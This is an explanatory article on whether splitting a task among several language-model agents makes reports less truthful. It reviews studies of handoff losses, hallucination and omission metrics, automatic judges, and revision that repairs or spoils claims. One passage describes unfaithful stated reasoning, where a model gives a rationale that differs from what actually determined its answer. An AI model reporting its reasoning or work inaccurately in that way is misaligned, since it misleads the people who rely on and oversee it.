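# When Dividing a Task Among Several AI Agents Makes the Result Less Truthful

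## What does it mean for a team of agents to be less truthful than one agent?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model running in a loop with its own instructions, tools (such as web search) and context, which is the text it can use at each step. One agent can do a whole task, or a designer can divide the task among several agents that pass work to one another. Many systems that write long research reports from web sources use several agents in this way.

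Evaluations of agent teams mostly count completed tasks, which does not measure truthfulness. A report can answer every question its reader asked and still contain false statements, claims that its sources do not support, citations to the wrong page, or findings without their original caveats. A team is less truthful than a single agent if its reports contain more of these errors when both start from the same material.

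### One report, written two ways

One example is a report on the safety of a new blood-pressure drug, with ten documents to draw on: trial papers, a regulator's review, and case reports.

A single agent loads all ten documents into one context, makes notes, drafts and revises, so it writes each sentence with the originals in view. But each document adds to its context load, the amount of text it has to attend to at each step. If the material outgrows the context, the agent resorts to compaction, replacing its own history with a summary, so it too may end up writing from a summary.

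In the divided version, an agent called the orchestrator reads the request and writes a brief for each of five workers (also called sub-agents). These briefs are the first five handoffs, and each worker receives only its brief, not the request itself. Each worker reads two documents and sends back a page of findings, which makes five more handoffs. The orchestrator then writes the report from the five pages, in the simplest version without opening any of the documents. Each worker handles about a fifth of the single agent's load, but every fact is now rewritten twice before it reaches the reader.

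Suppose the third document reports liver damage in 4 of 212 patients and adds that all four also took a statin. The worker writes "liver damage in about 2% of patients" on its page, and the agent writing the final report changes this to "the drug causes liver damage in about 2% of patients". Neither agent invented a number, but the first left out the statin and the second turned an association into a causal claim. The single agent can make a different kind of mistake, such as attributing the third document's figure to the trial in the seventh.

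Working systems often have more layers than this. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source report-writing systems in which searchers compress web pages, researchers write notes from the compressed text, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The paper compares this process to a game of telephone.

### Division is not replication

Much of the evidence that people cite about divided systems concerns replicated systems instead, in which several agents each attempt or revise the same whole task. In the simplest case, voting, a model answers one question several times and the most common answer is chosen (researchers call this self-consistency). In debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. In mixture-of-agents, a second layer of agents reads the first layer's answers and writes improved ones.

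For the drug report, replication would mean that five agents each read all ten documents, so no agent would depend on another's summary of a paper it had not read. Replicated agents can still persuade one another of a mistake, but that failure differs from losing the statin at a handoff, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) accordingly treats an orchestrator with sub-agents, peer debate and fully independent agents as separate architectures.

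The names of agents' roles don't reliably show whether a task is divided among them. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested a panel with a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a moderator, but every specialist read the whole case. A better test, from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single models, is whether every agent receives the same evidence or each holds a part that the others lack.

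### What to measure

Factual accuracy is the share of claims that agree with established facts. Source faithfulness is whether the material an agent received supports a claim. A claim can meet one standard but not the other. If the regulator's review contains a misprint, a report that repeats it is faithful to the source but factually wrong. If the model adds a correct fact from its training that none of the ten documents contains, the claim is unfaithful even though it is true.

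A hallucination rate is the share of claims that a judge finds contradicted or unsupported, and it means little unless the study states whether it counts contradicted claims, unsupported claims, or both. For example, Jang and colleagues count unverifiable claims as hallucinations on exam questions, but their source-based measure for patient notes counts only claims that the notes contradict.

None of these registers what is missing. Omission is a finding that was available and did not reach the final text. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, supply a usable pair of formulas:

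factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

factual recall = reference facts that the text covers ÷ all reference facts

One minus recall is then the omission rate. The reference facts come from retrieved documents, and each can be weighted by its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic, so omitting the statin lowers recall more than omitting the trial's start date.

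Hirsch and colleagues use "citation recall" to mean the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. A report can score badly on this measure even if every claim in it is true.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Agreement among agents can ruin calibration. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) debate the answers to a hard multiple-choice test. The copies agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of items, compared with 2.4% when the same model answered five times independently. Anyone who treated unanimity as a sign of reliability would have been misled more often after the debate.

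Unlike the others, reasoning faithfulness concerns the model rather than the world. A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. An agent may write that it trusted the seventh document because the trial was larger, when it actually trusted that document because it came last in its context. The explanation is unfaithful even if everything it says about the trial is true, so checking a rationale for false statements, as Jang and colleagues do, does not test faithfulness.

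### More tasks done, more falsehoods told

Suppose the client's request contains 20 questions. The single agent answers 12 of them in 60 claims, of which 3 (5%) are false. The divided system answers 17 in 100 claims, of which 9 (9%) are false. The divided system answers clearly more questions, but it is less truthful by both the number and the rate of false claims. Something similar happened in the clinical study, where teams beat the single model's task score in 23 of 36 comparisons, while hallucination clearly rose in eight and fell in four.

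Now the designer adds a checking agent that deletes every claim it cannot confirm. It deletes 40 claims, 7 false and 33 true. Of the 60 that remain, 2 are false, so the hallucination rate has dropped from 9% to 3.3%. But the true claims it deleted made up a third of the original report. The rate falls whenever the checker removes a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones, which even a quite careless checker can do.

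*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports this experiment on 916 answers that models had written from supplied documents. Of the 2,584 flagged claims that could be matched to human annotations, the annotators had not marked 1,549 as unsupported. Deleting flagged claims lowered the share of answers that the main judge called hallucinatory by 39 percentage points and kept 64.3% of the text. Rewriting them lowered it by 28 points and kept 80.1%. The measure counts an answer as hallucinatory if it contains one bad passage, so deleting sentences at random would also lower the share.

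*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a comparison of five training methods. The method with the highest precision on biographies produced 0.6 claims per response, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. A hallucination rate is close to useless for comparing two systems unless the number of claims is also reported.

### How a model judges claims

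Checking thousands of claims by hand is rarely practical, so researchers usually use a language model. One model splits the text into atomic claims, each a single checkable fact. The system then searches the supplied documents or the web for evidence, and a judge model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination in conversations, a planner also checks whether there is enough evidence and requests more searches if there isn't.

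Each step in scoring truthfulness adds error. Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Their scoring also gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search finds no evidence for the true claim. Automatic judges can also be more likely to flag an answer that includes extra detail. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested an automatic judge on 138 answers that two humans had both passed as free of hallucination. The judge flagged 52.9% of them, but 23.2% after the researchers removed everything beyond the core answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) audited 606 claims that a model had rejected as contrary to the guidelines and found that only about half were real errors.

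Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. The two annotators in the clinical study agreed on 64% of exam claims, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Judging errors do limited harm to a comparison between one agent and a team if they affect both equally, but errors that depend on length and style are worrying. If the team writes longer, more elaborate reports, a judge that penalizes elaboration will probably rate it as less truthful, whether or not it is.

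### What a matched comparison holds equal

A matched comparison keeps the model, tools, information and computing budget the same and changes only the arrangement of agents. Most comparisons fail on the budget, because a team makes many model calls and the single agent often makes one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record: tokens (word fragments) the model uses for thinking, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so experimenters using this method choose in advance which ones count. They can credit the team with a gain only if the single model had at least as much of those resources, and can rule a gain out if the single model performed as well as the team with no more of them.

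The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 pairings of models and tests from an earlier study of debate and reports that five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single run. But a simple vote over the agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement came from repeated sampling, and debate then lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

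The evidence is mixed. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat teams given equal thinking tokens. They also argue that teams become competitive when the single agent uses its context poorly. At comparable compute, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds debate 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents 2.7 points ahead of voting. These gaps are small, both methods replicate the task instead of dividing it, and the scores measure correct answers rather than truthful reports. A fair test of division would also have to give the single agent and the team the same ten documents and report how many claims each makes.

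### Repair and damage

In most teams, one agent revises what another wrote. Whether the revision helps depends on how good the draft was. A small calculation, again with illustrative rates, shows why.

Let *e* be the share of false claims in a draft. The reviser repairs a false claim with probability *r* and spoils a true one with probability *a*. The new share of false claims is

*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

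which is lower than *e* only when *e* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *r*). With *r* = 0.30 and *a* = 0.02 the threshold is 6.25%. In a draft of 100 claims with 10 false, the reviser repairs 3 and spoils 1.8 on average, so the false share falls from 10% to 8.8%. With 5 false, it repairs 1.5 and spoils 1.9, and the share rises to 5.4%. The same reviser improves the first draft and harms the second, because a good draft offers little to repair and a great deal to damage.

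*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) sets out the same accounting and applies it to 500 arithmetic problems, which one model answered after reading another's worked solution. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open models revised their own answers, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The table applies the threshold to some of their counts. The measured rows count wrong answers, not false claims.

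| Case | Wrong before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Threshold | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, weaker draft | 10.0% | 30% | 2% | 6.25% | 8.8% |
| Illustration, better draft | 5.0% | 30% | 2% | 6.25% | 5.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, yes/no reading questions (Zhang) | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, same questions (Zhang) | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
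| Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solution (Reitich) | 16.2% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 40.8% | 32.6% |
| Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solution (Reitich) | 65.4% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 14.8% |

If the two rates stay constant, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes for each question, repeated revision moves the error share towards the threshold, whether it starts above or below, and it then stays there.

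Masimov and colleagues traced individual claims through such a step. The correction loop cleanly fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors that their clinical expert confirmed, and genuine errors remained in only 1.7% of final answers, so the loop was well worth having. But the correction itself introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still present, often because the checker rejected a correct claim and the rewriter then made it wrong.

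A handoff is also a rewriting, and it usually starts from an accurate text. If the ten documents contain no errors, there is nothing to repair, so only *a* matters. At 2% damage per rewriting, 2% of the claims in the single agent's report are false, because it is one step from the documents. The divided system's report is two steps away, and an orchestrator that cannot see the originals cannot repair the damage from the first step, so nearly 4% of its claims are false. By this arithmetic, the divided system is more truthful only if the lighter context load reduces the damage at each step to below about 1%.

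## Do several agents make more false statements than one?

Some experiments have found that several agents make more false statements than one, and others have found that they make fewer. The most careful experiment tests replicated systems. Only a few small experiments divide a task and then check whether the results are true, and most of those also change things other than the number of agents.

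### Several readings of the same clinical case

Jang and colleagues gave four models three clinical tasks of 200 items each: answering exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding statements in a discharge summary that the hospital record does not support. Each model did every task alone and as a panel, a debate and a hierarchy. In the panel, three specialists answer and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support. In the debate, three agents argue for two rounds and another agent writes the final answer. The hierarchy is a form of mixture-of-agents in which three agents propose answers, three refine them and a seventh combines the results. The same model fills every role and every agent sees the whole case, so the study tests replication and cannot show what is lost when one agent hands work to another.

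The scoring covers a system's written reasoning as well as its answer, because a doctor may act on either. For exam questions, a judge model checks each claim against the case, the answer options and a doctor's explanation, then looks up anything still unsettled in 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference works. The judge labels a claim contradicted if these sources refute it, and fabricated if they neither support nor refute it. For the two tasks based on patient records, the judge flags claims that contradict the record and pairs of claims that cannot both be true. The hallucination rate is the share of claims in each rationale that the judge flags, averaged over all rationales.

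In 12 of the 36 comparisons, hallucination changed by more than sampling noise would readily explain. The four decreases were all with GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases were spread across the other three models. If extra agents made no difference, chance would produce about two such changes, so 12 is too many to dismiss. But each result comes from one run, and the three multi-agent arrangements share a single-agent baseline, so a lucky baseline run would make all three look worse.

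| Model | Bad exam claims, working alone | Average change with several agents | Average change after seeing its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | −1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 20.3% | +0.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | +1.7 points | +0.3 points |

These changes are much smaller than the differences between models. On the exam, no arrangement changed the result for GPT-5.4-mini or Llama by more than about 5 points, while the two models differ by 14 points. In this setting, switching to a better model would prevent far more false claims than changing how agents running a worse model are arranged.

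Some of the increases may not come from false statements. With the panel, the share of DeepSeek's exam claims that were contradicted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share counted as fabricated rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. A true claim counts as fabricated if the textbooks don't cover it, so the panel may have added some correct but obscure details. Jang and colleagues treat the fabrication rate as an upper bound.

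Adding more agents had very little effect on hallucination. The researchers raised the number of specialists, debaters or proposers from three to seven for the strongest and weakest of these models. On average, hallucination rose by 0.5 points on the exam and fell by 0.2 points on the patient notes. Only one of the 12 changes was distinguishable from zero.

Replacing the last agent had a much larger effect. When the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini combine the answers that Llama agents had proposed in the hierarchy, the share of contradicted exam claims fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini's share when it works alone (4.2%). The share was also low, at 3.1%, when a Llama agent combined GPT-5.4-mini's proposals. Jang and colleagues conclude that hallucination stays high only if both the proposers and the last agent are weak.

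That is a little too optimistic for models of middling ability. On the error-finding task, 9.6% of Qwen's claims contradicted the record when Qwen combined its own proposals, compared with 32.0% when it combined Llama's. Qwen had the original record both times, so bad proposals misled it even though it could have checked them. An orchestrator that receives only its workers' summaries could not check them against the record.

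To find out why the effect's direction depends on the model, Jang and colleagues tested how well each model corrects itself, since some agent rewrites earlier text in every arrangement. They gave each model a list of the claims that the judge had flagged in its answer and asked it to answer again. The list included the refuting passage only for contradicted exam claims. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%, DeepSeek by 31% and Qwen by 19%. Llama's 10% cut was within the noise, and Llama introduced new self-contradictions at about twice the rate of the others.

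The models rank in the same order on this test as in their response to teamwork. With four models, that would happen by chance once in 24 times. But their exam error rates when working alone also follow this order, so almost any measure of general ability would have fitted equally well. The test also gives each model a list of its errors, while agents in a team have to find them. Self-correction is still a plausible mechanism. GPT-5.4-mini had the best drafts, so by the repair-and-damage calculation it had the most to lose from revision. It improved anyway, which implies that it seldom spoils a true claim.

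The comparison is uneven because every team makes at least four model calls and the single model makes one. The agents also had no search tools, and the scoring ignores omissions. Tools don't seem to eliminate false statements, though. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* compared tool-using agent systems with plain models and found that accuracy rose modestly, with no statistically significant gains, and that hallucinations persisted. One of the systems used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the model it was built on.

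### Passing an answer down a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Hallucination Cascade*. The first agent in their chains answers a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent receives the question and all the earlier answers, then writes an updated answer. This is also replication, because each agent rewrites the whole answer. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B.

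Their hallucination score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how far each claim is from a list of reference facts with a judge model's estimate that the claim is unsupported. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 40% of claims are false. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. Factual accuracy, which the researchers define as agreement with verified reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

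This is partly because agents remove claims as well as correct them. Jamshidi and colleagues matched the claims in each answer to those in the next. They classed 35.2% of the matches as corrections, 19.4% as false claims that became weaker, 21.3% as false claims that survived, and 7.3% as false claims that got worse. Another 11.4% of claims disappeared, and 3.8% were "overcorrected", meaning that an agent distorted or needlessly removed a true claim. Deletion can lower the hallucination score without correcting anything, and overcorrection lowers accuracy. The classification has no category for true claims that survived intact, so we can't use it to calculate what share of true claims each rewrite damages.

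A more serious problem is that the main test appears unable to separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of the model in that position. GPT-5.3's average score is 0.417564, exactly the mean of the first-agent scores in the two kinds of chain (0.412643 and 0.422485). LLaMA's average is 0.272413, exactly the third-agent score. The overall average of 0.360914 is also exactly what we would get if GPT-5.3 wrote 500 of the answers, DeepSeek 500 and LLaMA 250, which are the numbers of first, second and third places in the chains. It looks as if GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third. If so, the headline fall in scores could simply mean that LLaMA's answers score lower on this measure.

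The single-agent baseline seems to be GPT-5.3 again, because its score (0.418) and accuracy (0.792) match the first-agent averages. It therefore doesn't show how LLaMA performs alone, which is the comparison needed here.

A further test with all six orders of the three models partly separates the two effects, and it is better evidence for the chain than the headline figure. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, well below the 0.418 it gets when it writes first, and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 0.789 or 0.791. When LLaMA came last, the score was lower still (0.263 or 0.271), but so was accuracy (0.772 or 0.769). So reading two earlier answers seems to have helped GPT-5.3, and much of the lost accuracy seems to come from LLaMA rather than from the length of the chain.

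This result is not evidence that different models, or even several agents, are needed. A single model revising its own answer scored 0.371, achieving about half the improvement seen with GPT-5.3 in last place. Giving a single model retrieved documents worked better. The paper reports two scores for that baseline, 0.333 and 0.352, but it was more accurate than the chain in both cases.

### Dividing a security review

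*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that actually divides a task among agents. The system reads an application's source code and lists ways someone might attack the application. For each threat, it draws a tree of attack steps, labels each step with a technique from MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods), and suggests countermeasures. One agent reads the code and summarises the project, another uses that summary to list the threats, and separate workers then develop the threats in parallel.

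For comparison, a single agent with the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the same tools for reading code produced the whole analysis in one conversation. Three models scored both versions' analyses of seven applications from 0 to 1, and a fourth model could lower those scores but not raise them. The single agent scored higher on threat statements (0.71 against 0.63), technique labels (0.63 against 0.29) and countermeasures (0.78 against 0.68). The divided system scored higher on attack trees (0.64 against 0.59).

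The largest gap comes mainly from how the techniques were labeled, not from dividing the task. In the divided system, a text-similarity program chose the labels, while the single agent named the techniques itself. Bad labels may also have made the countermeasures worse, since an agent writes one for each technique the program picks.

The threat statements are more informative because the system writes them before any labelling. The divided system's agent writes them from a summary of the code, while the single agent works from the code itself. The most common defects raters found in the divided system's threats were overclaiming and references to components that the summary did not mention. An agent filling gaps in a summary would make such mistakes. The raters also judged both versions against the same summary, which should have favoured the divided system if it favoured either.

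Even in this comparison, the systems differed in more than the number of agents. The divided system had automatic format checks and could retry failed steps. It cost $7.78 per application, compared with $1.33 for the single agent, and wrote 240 attack steps on average, compared with 87. Assuming the single agent labelled all of its steps, the divided system produced about 70 defensible labels to the single agent's 55, but about 170 bad ones to its 32, roughly five times as many.

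The scores are also ratings of general quality. The absence of fabricated content is one of five criteria for threat statements, and Leo and colleagues did not measure a hallucination rate separately. Their result suggests that dividing a task can lower quality even at six times the cost, but it doesn't show how many extra falsehoods the handoffs caused.

### Testing a car's touchscreen

*ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes agents that test a car's touchscreen system. An agent receives an instruction, such as switching on Bluetooth, tries to carry it out, and reports whether the function works. A false alarm is a false statement, because the agent says that a working function is broken.

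The divided system uses four agents at each step. One looks at the screen and chooses an action, another finds the right button in the interface's code, a third checks that choice, and a fourth compares the screen before and after the action. The single agent does all of this in one growing conversation. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 30 functions, 25 working and 5 faulty.

| First run | Single agent | Divided system |
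|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms | 18 | 10 |
| Real faults found (of 5) | 5 | 3 |
| Runs aborted without a verdict | 0 | 8 |
| Model calls | 638 | 1,218 |

Azevedo and colleagues report this as a fall in the false-alarm rate from 72.0% to 52.6% and a rise in accuracy from 40.0% to 54.5%. Both measures exclude aborted runs. The divided system gave the same number of correct verdicts but eight fewer false ones, and so eight fewer verdicts altogether.

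This is still an improvement in truthfulness, because an engineer who sees an aborted run knows to look again, whereas a false alarm leads someone to hunt for a fault that doesn't exist. But the divided system also aborted on two of the five real faults. When it reported a fault, it was right 23.1% of the time, hardly better than the single agent's 21.7%.

The researchers think that the single agent confused its own mistakes with faults in the car. It would press the correct button, then misremember what it had done and blame the system. The agent that judged the outcome in the divided system had no such history to misread. This explanation is plausible, but any of several other differences could also have reduced false alarms. The single agent saw the interface's code while choosing its actions, and the divided system had an extra checking agent, different rules for retrying, and nearly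 twice as many model calls.

The numbers are also small. If the runs were independent, the gap between the two false-alarm rates would be about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. When the researchers ran the divided system five times on one difficult function, it reported success once, reported a fault twice, and aborted twice.

After the first run, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated every test that had ended in a reported fault or an abort. Both systems then had 20 correct verdicts, 8 false alarms and 2 aborted runs, and both had found all five faults. As in the clinical study, a better model mattered more than how the agents were arranged.

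### A tax decision split among workers

The closest thing to a matched comparison of dividing a task is a small experiment on value-added tax. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, used 40 invented sales between businesses and customers in different countries. Each sale has a correct answer under a fixed set of rules, so a system's final statement is either right or wrong. To reach it, the system has to classify the goods, decide which country's tax applies, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the customer accounts for the tax.

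Santos kept the model, tools, rules and orchestrator the same and changed only how many workers shared the five steps. Each version handled every case five times. One worker doing all the steps got 72.0% of the answers right, two intermediate splits each got 83.0%, and five narrow workers got 77.0%. Dividing the steps helped, though it appeared to help less with five workers than with the intermediate splits. That last difference did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance.

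A single agent with the same token budget and no orchestrator scored 6.5 points lower than the intermediate split chosen for the comparison. With only 40 cases, this difference could be due to chance. The best reading is that moderate division did no detectable harm here and may have helped.

That changed when Santos planted a false record in the process. The record was in the correct format, so it passed the automatic checks. Every version became less accurate, and the most divided ones lost the most accuracy, which reversed the original ranking. A worker that receives only an earlier worker's record presumably has little to check it against. Obvious failures, such as a worker timing out or a tool going down, did no comparable harm to any version. A divided system can restart after an obvious failure, but it has no reason to restart when a false record looks plausible.

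### What developers report about their own systems

Some developers who compare their own systems with a single model report large drops in hallucination. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 33.6% for the models alone to 20.6% for the framework. Omissions also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the framework did not become more truthful just by saying less.

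*A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) reports that 93.0% of the platform's answers were free of hallucination, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. The platform also passed all 40 of its security tests, while the single agent passed 21, which suggests that the platform had safeguards the single agent lacked. Results like this can show that a product works better than a bare model, but they are weak evidence that dividing the work is the reason.

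### Why the results point in opposite directions

The number of agents can't explain these differences, because the effect of dividing the work sometimes changes direction within a single study. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, an orchestrator passes a case to specialist agents that look for warning signs of a dangerous cause. With one style of prompt, dividing the work raised the share of false warnings from a small model (Qwen-8b) from 46% to 62%. With another style, it lowered the share from 50% to 40%. For three larger models, dividing the work lowered the share with either prompt.

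How the task is divided also matters. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods with GPT-5. In the first, four agents each took one part of an analysis in turn, and a judge rated the result better than a single agent's in 80 of 100 runs. In the second, one step extracted facts from the request and the next wrote the answer from those facts. That result was rated better in only 34 of 100 runs. Each set of 100 runs repeated one task, and GPT-5 was also the judge, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But in the method that did badly, the writer depended entirely on what the earlier step had extracted. A revised version of that method did better, winning 8 of 10 runs.

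This fits the clinical study, where the last agent had the most influence and could always see the original case. An agent that rewrites other agents' work can improve it if it recognises errors and has something to check the work against. GPT-5.4-mini met both conditions. Llama had the case but often failed to use it, and the writer in the second GPT-5 test had only the extracted facts.

Studies disagree partly because they treat omissions differently. The touchscreen testers made fewer false statements partly by aborting, and the chain of models did so partly by deleting claims. Whether that counts as being more truthful depends on what the reader assumes about anything left out. *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a patient with an enlarged heart. A single model identified it correctly, but a multi-agent workflow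 using the same model dropped the finding and reported the X-ray as normal. In a medical report, an omission can become a false statement. With a different model and set of images, the workflow recovered findings that the single model had missed.

The comparison also depends on the single agent's workload. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, an orchestrator assigned each clinical task in a batch to a separate worker, while a single agent handled the whole batch. With 5 tasks, the divided system was right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the figures were 65.3% and 16.6%. No worker needed another's findings, so dividing the batch removed most of the load and lost almost no information.

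Most reports are not like that, because their conclusions depend on several findings. Both pressures applied in the tax experiment. When one worker did everything, errors tended to begin at the choice of country, an early step. With five workers, they tended to begin at the final decision, which depends on all the others.

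## What is lost when one agent summarises its work for the next?

An agent that works from another agent's summary has only the information that the summary includes. Agents can drop a claim, make it vaguer, change it, or draw an inference from it. Inferences are the hardest to undo, because the claim they are based on may no longer appear in the text.

### One sentence through three summaries

Suppose that a worker takes notes on one of the ten documents about the blood-pressure drug, another agent merges several workers' notes into a digest, and the orchestrator writes the report from the digest. With invented figures, one finding might change like this:

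| Text | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Trial paper | By March 2024, the drug had lowered blood pressure by 11.8 points in patients with healthy kidneys. |
| Worker's notes | In patients with healthy kidneys, the drug lowered blood pressure by about 12 points (2024). |
| Digest | The drug lowers blood pressure by about 12 points. |
| Report | The drug lowers blood pressure by a third more than the standard treatment, so doctors should prefer it. |

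The worker's notes are a fair summary, since they only round the number and shorten the date. The digest causes the error by dropping the condition, so the claim now covers patients with kidney disease, for whom the trial paper reports no result. The orchestrator then compares the 12 points with the 9 points that another worker noted for the standard treatment. The arithmetic is correct and no agent invented a number, but nothing supports the recommendation for patients with kidney disease. Readers can't find the problem by looking up the original figure, because the report no longer contains that figure.

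Whether real chains of agents behave like this depends largely on what each agent has to do with the text it receives.

### Retelling and copying

Early experiments imitated the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one text, a lorry driver is fined after his load of slabs falls off and wrecks a £50,000 car. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, a bus is fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, a small car receives $50,000 in compensation. The figure of 50,000 remained in every round while its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout, so a check for the number alone would have passed every version.

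Texts lost much less when the other language was French. Stricter instructions also helped, as did a very low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and most of the tests involved translation, so this work shows that errors can accumulate but doesn't establish how fast they do so in current systems.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a similar test with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it, such as the $4.7 million budget, the 6–3 council vote and a councilman's warning that costs were likely to rise. Each agent in a chain of 100 received only the previous agent's message and was told to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details reached the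 end, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names tended to survive, while quotes, attributions and hedges tended to disappear. Asking for a final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details. People who read the retold texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

An instruction to share the important parts encourages each agent to leave things out. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested what happens when agents are asked to pass on everything instead. Each chain started with a brief containing twelve facts, and the agents rewrote the complete brief six times. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in each of five formats, from free prose to structured data. In one format, Zeng told the agents to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word, and all of the facts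 survived. Giving the agents some analysis to do at each step changed the results by less than two percentage points.

A much weaker model (1.5 billion parameters) kept 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. In three of the formats, it seems to have often kept the names and numbers but lost what they referred to, as happened with the £50,000.

So a chain of handoffs doesn't destroy facts by itself. Zeng concludes that serious loss requires either a weak model or agents that transform the content. But a summary with a length limit always transforms the content, so Zeng's figures are closer to a best case than to what a team writing a research report should expect.

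Faithful copying also preserves errors. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains, the wrong name survived the remaining three handoffs in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. No later agent could have corrected it, because nothing else in the message implied the right name.

### Passing on the whole document

Agents can damage a text even when they don't have to shorten it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. A model makes an edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then tries to undo it in a new session with no memory of the first. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the result with the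 original.

After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

The damage came in bursts. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss, while many others lost almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no loss that large in 62% of its runs. A constant damage rate, like the 2% per rewriting in the earlier arithmetic, can describe the average loss but not this pattern. A designer who inspects a few handoffs and finds them clean therefore has only weak evidence that the rest are clean.

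Better models also make errors that are harder to notice. Missing content made up 70% to 73% of the damage for two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for two Claude models. The rest was content that was present but wrong. A reader may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but has to check every entry to find a changed amount.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) calls the test a stress test and notes that working systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Python code lost less than 1% on average. Models are also improving quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%, and current models probably keep more.

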